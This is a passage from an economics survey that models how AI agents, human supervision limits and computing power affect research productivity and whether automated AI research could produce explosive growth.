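Making agents faster, by contrast, reduces the number that one solver can support. If the agents that solve 90% of problems work ten times as fast, they also ask for help ten times as often, so a solver can support only 10 of them. The solver still handles the same number of problems a year, because the limit is on how much work one person can supervise.

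In this model a worker knows when it has failed, whereas Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider agents whose mistakes can go unnoticed, so people have to check the results. For work that can be measured, they treat human time and agent labour as perfect substitutes, but count only the share of agent labour that humans can verify. They then raise this total and scarce human steering to exponents that sum to one, and multiply the two. If people can check the work of only 500 agents, increasing the number from 500 to 1,000 halves the verified share and adds nothing useful.

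Checking is harder when errors take longer to show. Catalini and colleagues contrast a compiler error, which appears in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which may take years to succeed or fail. The value of k should therefore differ greatly between fields. One person might supervise hundreds of agents speeding up a program that has a reliable automatic test, but only a few agents designing a ten-year medical study.

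Measurements of how many agents people run are recent and come mostly from software work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed a week's use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in June 2026. Among users at OpenAI, 28.6% ran five or more agents at once at some point that week, and 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, compared with about two-thirds of users outside the company.

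These figures show how many agents people chose to run, which may be well below what they could manage. They also cover the whole company, not only its researchers. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean more useful supervision. *Your parallel Agent limit* (Osmani, 2026) cites the programmer Simon Willison's remark that running four agents in parallel left him worn out by 11 in the morning.

OpenAI reports that agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than humans before June 2026, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Over six months, humans still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

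A rise from below 1 to 3.1 in under three months is far faster than any growth in human staff. R can grow much faster than H while k is rising, and the number of humans determines growth only after ψk stops increasing. But hours of agent work do not measure ψ, so research effort may have risen much less than agent time.

### Where displaced researchers go

The headcount constraint removes people from research but does not specify what they do afterwards. A second constraint in Tritsaris's model divides a fixed human workforce between research and the production of goods, so anyone who leaves research goes into production. The effect is small because only 1.5% of the workforce is in research at baseline, and moving half of those people would enlarge the production workforce by less than 0.8%.

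They might also stay in research and do something else. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) places questions along a line, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer and become useless beyond a certain distance. "Geniuses" can work out an answer anywhere, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. This cost rises at least as steeply for AI as for humans. Human geniuses therefore have their greatest advantage on the questions furthest from existing knowledge, and move to those questions when AI arrives. AI takes the nearer questions and, if it is efficient enough, displaces routine workers entirely.

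That result depends on the best humans staying ahead of AI. If AI became cheaper than the best humans at reaching distant answers, then under the same equations humans would be at their greatest disadvantage on those questions.

Ide and Talamàs find that AI with the knowledge of an ordinary worker pushes people out of routine work and into helping with difficult problems. If AI instead has the knowledge of the people who give that help, it takes over their role and pushes the least knowledgeable of them back into routine work.

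The number of research posts is not fixed if displaced researchers find new research to do. If they leave research for good, the loss can grow over time. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to judge work by first doing it, so automating junior jobs reduces the number of people who can later check AI's work. In the supervision equation, a laboratory that replaces its junior staff raises V today but may have fewer qualified supervisors in ten years, and so a smaller H.

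### When each limit applies

A fixed number of posts is most realistic where research needs something that neither money nor AI can quickly supply, such as time on a particular telescope. The telescope can point in only one direction at a time, so a virtual researcher who uses it takes a human's turn. A new software research project at a company needs little beyond computing power and somebody's attention, so a limit on budget or supervision is a more realistic assumption there.

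Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, works out when a shortage of openings for work, or "slots", would displace people. If AI can work alone and there is more computing power than the slots can use, AI fills them all. People who can solve only problems that AI can also solve lose their jobs, while those who can solve harder problems keep theirs and handle the ones AI cannot. If every slot requires a human, human time is the bottleneck and nobody is unemployed. Garicano's example of this second case is radiology, where legal liability and the variety of real cases keep a person in every slot. AI models beat radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, but demand for radiologists has since reached a record.

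The number of slots can also grow. In Garicano's model, a solved problem is worth 1, AI solves a fraction z of the problems it attempts, and turning a vague need into a task that AI can attempt costs C. If z is 0.6 and C is 0.4, each new slot is worth more than it costs, so firms keep creating them until computing power is scarce again. If C is 0.7, firms stop creating slots, and AI competes with people for the existing ones.

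C includes the cost of specifying the task, supplying data and verifying the result. In research, verification is often the most expensive of these. If results are cheap to verify, a field can open new lines of work for AI without taking people off old ones, and each person can supervise more AI work. Where verification takes a long experiment or an expert's judgement, new slots are expensive and k is low, so adding virtual researchers does little unless the number of qualified people also grows.

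## AI effectiveness set from outside or produced by research

A laboratory can also raise research effort by making its virtual researchers better instead of more numerous, which the equations represent as a rise in AI effectiveness, ψ. Economists have modelled ψ as exogenous, either constant or growing at a given rate. They have also modelled it as endogenous, either rising with the economy's automation or knowledge or produced by its own idea production function.

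Suppose that virtual researchers supply nearly all research effort, so that R = ψV, and that their number grows at a rate v. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of R. The examples below use λ = 1, β = 3.1 and v = 1%.

| AI effectiveness, ψ | Long-run growth of A | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | λv/β | 0.3% |
| Grows at a given rate g | λ(v+g)/β | 6.8% if g = 20% |
| Rises in proportion to A^η | λv/(β−λη), or explosive if λη > β | 0.5% if η = 1 |
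| Has its own idea production function | λ(v+g)/β, where g comes from that function | 1.9% if g settles at 5% |

In the tool equation, H takes the place of V and the formulas are otherwise the same.

### Constant effectiveness

Tritsaris starts with a constant ψ, on the grounds that technologies such as AI "have not yet produced widespread effects on production and economies". If the single AI term in that model stands for effectiveness, the equation is

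dA/dt = ζ H^α ψ^ξ A^(1−β)

with α and ξ at 0.4, as before, and a baseline β of 0.5. The number of human researchers is also constant. If growth in A starts at g₀, then after t years it is

g₀ / (1 + βg₀t)

Growth therefore falls from 2% to 1.3% after 50 years and 1% after 100. If ψ doubled at the start, growth would jump to 2.6%, then fall to 1.6% after 50 years and 1.1% after 100. A would end up 74% above its old path. Better AI raises growth permanently only if β = 0, which is Romer's case.

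If AI has had little effect on the economy so far, a model can reasonably leave out feedback from the economy to AI. This made an exogenous ψ defensible in 2025, but it does not justify a constant ψ, because a technology can improve quickly before it is widely used. In the data that Tadepalli uses, the length of software and research tasks that AI systems complete half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so a constant ψ was already hard to reconcile with the evidence in 2025.

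### Growth at a given rate

The next simplest assumption is that ψ grows at a rate the modeller takes from past trends or expert judgement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does this for the product ψV. In its baseline, research effort grows 4% a year, which with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 makes A grow 1.25% a year. In its AI scenario, effective research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI matches total human effort. Technology ends the decade at about 50 times its starting level, which would have taken more than 300 years at the baseline rate.

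With research effort growing fivefold a year, the growth rate of A levels off at about 65% a year. This is extremely fast, but it is not explosive growth in the strict sense, because the growth rate does not keep rising without limit.

A variant by Almeida and colleagues applies a given rate of AI progress to the duplication exponent instead. AI screens out dead ends, so more researchers can work without wasting effort, and λ rises with the logarithm of AI knowledge, B. If λ = k ln B, the growth rate of A itself changes at the proportional rate

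k [ln(B) × growth of R + ln(R) × growth of B] − β × growth of A

If the number of researchers is constant, the first term in the brackets is zero. Growth in A is then steady when

growth of A = k ln(R) × growth of B / β

The published paper swaps the coefficients in equations 15 and 16, so that β multiplies the growth of AI knowledge and k ln(R) is in the denominator. This does not follow from equation 13, and it would mean growth is faster when ideas are harder to find. If k ln(R) is 0.5, β is 3.1 and AI knowledge grows by 20% a year, the correct formula gives growth in A of 3.2%, while the published one gives 124%. The error does not affect the paper's main simulations, which use a different pair of equations.

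Setting the rate of AI progress from outside the model takes for granted the research behind that progress. In Tadepalli's baseline, the efficiency of AI systems rises 2.5-fold a year while research inputs at the leading laboratories, measured mainly by staff, rise about 2.4-fold. At that rate, a laboratory with 5,000 people would have more than 25 million after ten years, so the growth cannot last long. Past progress in ψ is therefore a poor guide to future progress once staff growth slows, unless AI takes over the work that the extra people would have done.

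### Automation and the cost of checking ideas

Tritsaris next lets ψ rise with the share of tasks in the economy that machines do. An industrial robot controlled by an AI system, for example, also sends back data that can improve the system. If z is the automated share, then

ψ = ψ₀ (1 + cz)

The baseline value of c is 2. Since z cannot exceed 1, automating the whole economy can at most triple ψ. Tripling ψ would raise the flow of ideas by 55% and the eventual level of A by a factor of 2.4, and growth would fade as before.

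The feedback can continue only if there are always new tasks to automate. Tritsaris therefore adds an equation in which research creates tasks, and AI makes that research more productive. Suppose the number of automated tasks keeps pace with the total and the human research workforce grows by 1% a year. At the baseline values, and before any validation costs, A eventually grows by 4% a year, compared with 0.8% when ψ is constant. The feedback would be explosive if ξ were greater than β, as it is for some of the values Tritsaris explores. But this result depends on ψ rising in proportion to the number of automated tasks, and it is not obvious that doubling that number would make AI twice as good at research.

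Tritsaris notes that ψ could depend directly on the stock of knowledge, but keeps the two separate because frontier AI research "remains primarily with the academic sector". In 2025, however, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were building the leading models.

Even if automation raises AI effectiveness, knowledge may not grow faster. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, more automation always makes AI better at combining ideas, but it also leads firms to choose combinations that are closer to each other. These combinations add less knowledge and create fewer opportunities for later research. Beyond a certain level of automation, this loss outweighs the gain and growth slows.

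Tritsaris also adds a cost of generating and validating ideas, which covers peer review, prototypes, regulation and energy:

dA/dt = ζ H^α ψ^ξ A^(1−β) − κA^θ

At the baseline, κ is 0.1 and θ is 2. Validation costs rise faster than the flow of new ideas, so A eventually reaches a level where the two are equal and growth stops. Doubling ψ raises this ceiling by only 20%. If the human research workforce grows by 1% a year, the ceiling rises by 0.27% a year and A follows it. In the long-run formula, validation costs have the same effect as raising β from 0.5 to 1.5.

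The term κA^θ is hard to justify. The work of checking new ideas should depend mainly on how many new ideas there are, but this term depends on everything already known and removes ideas from the stock. At A = 1, an economy loses 10% of its knowledge a year, and at A = 2 it loses 20%. If a fixed share of new ideas failed validation instead, the flow of new ideas would be smaller by that share and there would be no ceiling. Growth could still slow sharply if AI produced ideas faster than people could check them, but checking would then limit only how many new ideas become usable each year.

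The paper also describes a case in which ideas grow faster than validation costs and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. This case requires β below zero, which is outside the range the paper allows.

### Two linked stocks of knowledge

Almeida and colleagues go further and give AI its own idea production function. Their main model has two stocks, general knowledge A and AI knowledge B, and each makes research on the other more productive:

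growth rate of A = (B H₁)^λ A^(−β)

growth rate of B = (A H₂)^μ B^(−γ)

H₁ and H₂ are the human researchers in the two fields. B corresponds to ψ because it multiplies the effort of each person working on general knowledge. In the AI equation, μ is the duplication exponent and γ is idea difficulty.

Growth is steady when the extra research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of ideas in both fields. If both groups of researchers grow at a rate n, this requires

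β × growth of A = λ × (growth of B + n)

γ × growth of B = μ × (growth of A + n)

Solving the two together gives

growth of A = λ(γ+μ)n / (βγ − λμ)

growth of B = μ(β+λ)n / (βγ − λμ)

If β and γ are both positive, the economy settles at these rates when βγ is greater than λμ. The product βγ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in the two fields, and λμ measures how strongly each field helps the other.

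For the US economy, Almeida and colleagues set β = 3.1, from Bloom and colleagues' estimate, and γ = 0.4, from that paper's work on semiconductors. They set both duplication exponents to 0.8. βγ is then 1.24 and λμ is 0.64, so growth is stable. The results of their scenarios are:

| β | γ | Growth in researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.4 | 1% | A settles at 1.6% a year, B at 5.2% |
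| 3.1 | 0.4 | −1% | A at −1.6%, B at −5.2% |
| 3.1 | −0.4 | −1% | Steady state unstable, growth can explode |
| −1 | −2 | 1% or −1% | Explosive |

In the first scenario, AI makes a large difference. Without it, the same λ and β would give growth in A of only 0.26% a year. But even with AI, growth would go to zero if the number of researchers were constant.

The negative growth rates in the second scenario cannot be right, because both growth equations consist of positive numbers raised to powers and so cannot give a negative result. With fewer researchers every year, growth would approach zero and knowledge would level off, as in Jones's model of a shrinking population.

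Almeida and colleagues also ran the first set of parameters with Census Bureau projections, in which US population growth falls from 0.5% a year to slightly below zero by 2100. The steady-state formula then gives growth in general knowledge that falls from 0.8% a year to about −0.1% over the same period. In a simulation starting from today's estimated stocks of knowledge, AI knowledge grew explosively for about ten years and then slowed. At the end of the century, general knowledge was still growing at 2.6% a year and AI knowledge at 9%. The steady state is therefore a poor guide to growth this century, even if the model is correct.

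The most important omission is in the second equation. Better AI makes researchers in every other field more productive, but not those who work on AI. If it helped them in the same way, AI research effort would be A × B × H₂ instead of A × H₂, and the exponent on B would rise by 0.8, from −0.4 to 0.4. That is the same as setting γ to −0.4, the value in the third scenario. Growth in that scenario is explosive, even though the number of researchers is falling, if general knowledge starts out growing by more than about 0.2% a year and AI knowledge by more than about 1.7%.

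Almeida and colleagues describe the parameter values needed for an explosion as "very specific and perhaps unlikely". But their US calibration produces an explosion once AI can contribute as fully to AI research as to everything else.

### What has happened since the "not imminent" verdict

The paper appeared in January 2024 and concluded that a growth explosion was not imminent. One premise was that AI could become labour that accumulates like capital only with artificial general intelligence, which the paper regarded as science fiction. Until then, AI would be a narrow tool for human researchers.

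That division no longer holds. By August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working more hours than its people, and the company can increase those hours by buying more computing power. The agents still need human help, so they are not complete substitutes for researchers, but they are already a partly accumulable form of research labour.

The premise that AI does not help with AI research has also held up poorly. Tadepalli describes developers using their most capable systems to speed up work on the next ones, and companies reporting faster research as a result. The size of the speed-up is still disputed, and full participation, as in the modified equation above, is a much stronger condition than some speed-up.

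Later events have not tested the premise that research employment must eventually grow in line with population. Staff numbers at leading AI laboratories have grown far faster than population, but a small industry can sustain that for decades. The conclusion has also held so far, since world output is growing far more slowly than the 30% a year that the paper takes as its threshold.

### The feedback condition

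The effect on growth of AI's contribution to AI research is easiest to see in a model with one kind of knowledge. Suppose computing power is fixed, and virtual labour, ψV, is proportional to A^η and supplies nearly all research effort. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λη−β), so growth is explosive if λη exceeds β and constant if the two are equal. If λη is smaller, growth fades, even though AI keeps improving.

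In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) derives the case of η = 1. When A measures the efficiency of AI software, doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research work, so virtual labour is computing power multiplied by A. The exponent on A is then 1 + λ − β, and growth is explosive if λ exceeds β.

The condition looks unattainable for the economy as a whole, where η would have to exceed 3.1. The OECD's *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?* uses a related formula from Jones, in which long-run growth is n/(β−m), where n is population growth and m is the automated share of research. With β = 3.1, automating all research (m = 1) would raise growth only from 0.32% to 0.48%.

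For software, the same condition is close to being met. While research effort grows steadily, β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of R. AI efficiency grows η times as fast as A, so

λη/β = growth of AI efficiency / growth of research effort

Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by research growth of 0.86, both in log units per year, and gets 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has therefore slightly more than doubled efficiency. The main evidence for the 0.92 figure is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after allowing for better hardware. Tadepalli pools this evidence with three estimates based on the training of AI systems.

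The table compares this ratio with others Tadepalli collects from earlier studies of software and with the figure for the whole economy. The last column sets λ and η to 1.

| Field | λη/β | Range | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 0.32 | – | 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.9 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.8 |
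| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.5 |

Only the ratio of η to β is meaningful on its own, because knowledge has no natural unit. If a model measured A by the square of software efficiency, both η and β would be half as large. A β of 0.9 for software is comparable with 3.1 for the economy only if η is the same in both, and nobody has measured η for the economy. Historically, a 1% increase in research effort has been accompanied by a gain of about 1% in AI efficiency and about 0.3% in general productivity.

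Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the same comparison and concludes that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. It infers that AI able to fully automate its own development could lead to dramatically more advanced systems within months, even with fixed computing power. Tadepalli is less confident. The ratio exceeds 1 in only 56% of simulations that vary the inputs within published ranges, and Tadepalli adds a separate condition on how quickly AI learns to do new research tasks.

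The software estimates are also weaker than they appear in a table. Tadepalli's figure for research growth covers only the years since late 2022 and is based on staff numbers. Laboratories' computing power for experiments also grew greatly in each of those years. If some of the progress came from the added computing power, the ratio overstates what more researchers alone would achieve, the problem Whitfill and Wu address. The evidence for the whole economy covers more than eighty years, though it has the weaknesses that Ekerdt and Wu, among others, identified.

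How far the ratio exceeds the threshold greatly affects how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose AI takes over all AI research when efficiency is rising 2.5-fold a year, and initially supplies the same effort as the people it replaces. With a ratio of 0.83, efficiency would be rising only 1.6-fold a year after five years. With a ratio of 1.07, it would be rising 3.7-fold a year by then, and the equation would give infinite efficiency nearly 17 years after the takeover. With a ratio of 1.89, efficiency would become infinite after 2.3 years.

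Explosive growth in software would not by itself cause explosive growth in the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one without automated production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition for explosive growth to several fields that improve one another.

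### Delays and limits on parallel work

In the equation, any improvement in AI immediately increases the effort going into the next one. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new system first. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it changes what kind of growth is possible.

If A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting at 1 and with time measured in years, it becomes infinite after one year. If each improvement instead takes a year to feed back, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. A can reach infinity in finite time only if the delay shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds of improvement to fit into a finite period.

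Ord considers that very unlikely. Some improvements, such as better instructions for an existing agent, take seconds, but a better way of training models takes months and a new chip-making technology can take decades. Ord finds it more plausible that growth accelerates as AI shortens each generation, settles at a fast exponential rate when generations can get no shorter, and levels off as AI approaches some limit. The condition λη > β could correctly predict the initial acceleration but be wrong about everything after it.

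In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions whether λ can remain constant when the number of virtual researchers rises very quickly. If λ is constant, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress, however short the time. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence.

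Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort people and machines can use at once. The ceiling rises as they get better at dividing and coordinating work. If it is proportional to A^p, explosive growth requires both λη and λp to exceed β. If p is at least as large as η, the ceiling makes no difference. If p is smaller than η but λp still exceeds β, growth explodes more slowly. If λp equals β, automation can raise the growth rate but cannot make it keep rising.

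Historical data provide little evidence about p, because research workforces grew slowly enough that the ceiling seldom mattered. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

### Five years and fifty years

Over five years, a constant ψ is mainly useful for estimating what today's systems would contribute if progress stopped. Using it as a forecast means assuming that AI stops improving almost immediately. A ψ that depends on general productivity is little better as a forecast. If productivity grows by 2% a year, η would have to be about 46 to explain the recent 2.5-fold annual rise in AI efficiency. General knowledge clearly matters to AI research, but such a rapid rise must come mostly from work on AI itself.

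Taking the rate of AI progress as given is the most practical assumption for the next few years, as long as people still do most of the important work in AI research. It extends a measured trend and doesn't require a value for β. Once staff growth slows or AI supplies a large share of the effort, the assumed rate may be too high or too low. A separate idea production function is then the better choice because it can represent both changes. But estimates of λη/β lie on both sides of 1, so a five-year projection has to include rates of progress that fall, rise slowly or become explosive.

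Over fifty years, a growth rate set from outside the model is untenable unless it is far below the recent one, because growing 2.5-fold a year for that long would multiply AI efficiency by about 10^20. An idea production function for AI suits this period better because it makes progress depend on the resources put into it, but its exponents would have to hold at levels of knowledge far beyond any in the data. If Ord is right that AI will eventually level off, a constant ψ becomes reasonable again for the later decades, though at a much higher level than today's. Growth in A would then depend again on how fast the number of human and virtual researchers can increase.

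## Computing power as the supply of virtual researchers

The number of virtual researchers depends mainly on computer chips. Suppose a company has an amount K of compute and uses a share x of it to run AI workers. If each worker needs an amount c, then

V = xK/c

K rises when companies spend more on chips or when chips deliver more computation per dollar. The requirement c falls when engineers get the same work from fewer computations. The two changes multiply, so if K triples and c falls to a third, V rises ninefold.

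K has been growing very quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI found in 2025 that the computing power of installed NVIDIA chips was doubling every ten months. A later Epoch estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time for AI chips worldwide at seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Much of this growth comes from higher spending, which cannot keep rising at the recent rate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach $4 trillion in 2030.

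Computing requirements can fall without new chips, and AI systems already help reduce them. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 model, without human help, made several software changes that get more output from existing hardware. At the same cost, a company can then run more AI workers, which raises V, or a larger and more capable model, which raises AI effectiveness, ψ.

### Millions of researchers on one company's chips

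In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading developer's existing compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI systems reach the level of expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems.

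The calculation uses tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. The compute OpenAI has for running models could generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that amount as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10^13 by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. If a day's work could take up to ten times more or fewer tokens, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

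Most of the uncertainty comes from converting tokens to work. Chan and colleagues follow a method from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), in which Epoch AI tried two conversions. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and would give OpenAI 80 million digital workers. The second uses the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, and gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

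OpenAI's usage figures suggest that agents now need far more than 500,000 tokens a day. Median and 90th-percentile spending in its research organisation imply an average of at least $940 per person per day at customer prices. There are 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so an agent-workday costs at least $300. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists a price of $30 per million output tokens, so $300 would buy 10 million. At that rate, 10^13 tokens a day would support about a million agents. This is only a rough check, because much of the bill pays for text that agents read, and an agent may produce more or less in a working day than a person does.

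All these totals would also require the company to stop serving customers. If it moved only a tenth of its capacity for running models to research, a total of 20 million would fall to 2 million. Epoch's figure covers only tasks that AI could already do in 2025, and is not an estimate of how many whole jobs AI could take over.

Chan and colleagues add that, once AI research is fully automated, the present pace of efficiency improvements alone would multiply this workforce by 100 over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take between about eight months and two years. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the decline, so software improvements alone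 would take longer to produce a hundredfold fall.

These figures are estimates of how many AI workers the chips could run. How much research those workers would produce also depends on what else the company needs its chips for.

### Competing uses of compute

Training is a fixed cost because a model is trained once and every copy can use the result. Running AI workers is a recurring cost because each hour of work needs more computation. In AI research, experiments to test whether a new idea works can use as much computation as training a full model. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers.

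Most research compute goes to experiments and related work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which produce the released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai also spent most of their research compute on other things, including experiments, artificial training data and models they never released.

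Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of computing power that runs AI workers for research. OpenAI says only that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start.

Companies can move compute between uses quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models of that class fell 59% in a week, but OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. The chips moved from some training and experiments to others, so this is only indirect evidence that they could switch as easily to running AI workers.

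### An allocation example

Suppose research effort combines labour, both human and virtual, with the compute used for experiments, E:

R = (H + ψV)^a E^(1−a)

A 1% increase in labour raises R by a%. To keep the example simple, the company has already trained its model and divides its compute between AI workers and experiments. If b is the human-equivalent workforce it would have with all its compute running AI workers, then ψV = xb, and a share 1−x is left for experiments. Moving a little more compute to AI workers raises R in proportion to ab/(H+xb) and lowers it in proportion to (1−a)/(1−x). The two are equal at

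best x = a − (1−a)H/b

A negative answer means that the company should use all its compute for experiments.

If a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers, a = 0.5, and enough compute to run the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, it should use 45% of that compute for AI workers. It then has 5,500 researchers and can run 55% as many experiments as before, and R is 74% higher than without AI. If its compute could run only 500 researchers, it should use none for AI workers, because the experiments it would give up are worth more than the extra labour. AI workers become worth running once b exceeds 1,000, so a moderate improvement in AI could take a laboratory from using almost none to using many. OpenAI's hundredfold increase would be consistent with such a change, though it could also reflect researchers learning to use a tool that was already worthwhile.

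The value of a is uncertain. If a company minimises its costs, a equals labour's share of research spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.7, based on labour's share of all US research and development spending. AI companies spend much more on chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. The table gives the best share of compute to assign to AI workers when there are 1,000 human researchers.

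| Weight on labour, a | b = 500 | b = 10,000 | b = 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10% | 67% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| One third | 0% | 27% | 33% |

If b is 20 million, the central figure from Chan and colleagues, and a is 0.5, the laboratory would have about 10,000 times as many researchers as before but only half as many experiments. R would be about 71 times as high. A forecast that counted only researchers would overstate the increase in R by a factor of 140.

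More chips and better software also have different effects. Once AI supplies nearly all the labour, doubling the number of chips doubles both the AI workers and the experiments, so R doubles. Software that doubles the number of AI workers each chip can run leaves the number of experiments unchanged, so at a = 0.5 it raises R by only 41%. Software progress would contribute more if it also reduced the computing power each experiment needs.

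The difference matters for whether AI research could accelerate without more chips. Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, ignoring limits from compute and data. In their equation, each doubling of software quality raises its growth rate by 31%. If experiments stay fixed, aλ replaces λ. At a = 0.5, each doubling would lower the growth rate by 19%, so progress would slow. At a = 0.7, the growth rate would stay almost constant. With these estimates, progress accelerates only if a is above 0.72.

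### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The allocation example fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experiments at 1. People who expect rapid acceleration often argue that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose and design them more carefully. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test each idea at scale, however clever it is. Tadepalli's estimates do not settle this, because they cover only the compute that runs AI workers and leave out limits on training and experiments.

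Whitfill and Wu work out what follows from each view. With AI as a perfect substitute for human researchers, as before, and a fixed stock of compute, growth in software quality is explosive under these conditions:

| Elasticity between labour and experiments | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ = 1 | aλ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

If the condition for σ below 1 held, growth would be explosive even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so for practical purposes an explosion driven by software alone requires σ to be at least 1.

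They estimated σ from the way AI companies responded to prices. If a company wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost, and w is the wage and r the price of compute, then

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

If wages double relative to the price of compute and the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, σ, is 2, the company should use four times as much compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose more than proportionally. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

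This treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. But as the leading models grow, an experiment of realistic size needs more computation. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a version that divides research compute by training compute, which measures how many training runs near the size of the leading models a company could run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

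The two versions support opposite interpretations of the same history, in which companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If compute is measured in raw computation, it was getting cheaper, so companies were switching towards the cheaper input, as they do when inputs are substitutes. If it is measured in experiments near the size of the leading models, its price rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than computation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on it, presumably because they could not replace it with researchers.

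The results for different samples and methods are:

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate outside price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold of 1. Still, 0.89 is close enough to 1 that, with equal weights, R could rise to roughly 300 times its starting level before experiments stopped any further rise.

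The version with large experiments has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of large experiments in their data constant by construction, so they acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The regression also has training compute on both sides, which helps to explain why it fits the data almost perfectly. The assumed ratio is doubtful too, because the estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 implies that the remainder was nine times as large as those runs, rather than a third as large. A wrong ratio would not bias the estimate of σ if the true ratio were constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

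The raw-compute version has better data, but the result of its own test counts against it. If this version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes completely. Both versions also assume that prices drove the companies' choices. If a company bought more chips because it came to believe that larger models work better, it would appear to be substituting compute for staff.

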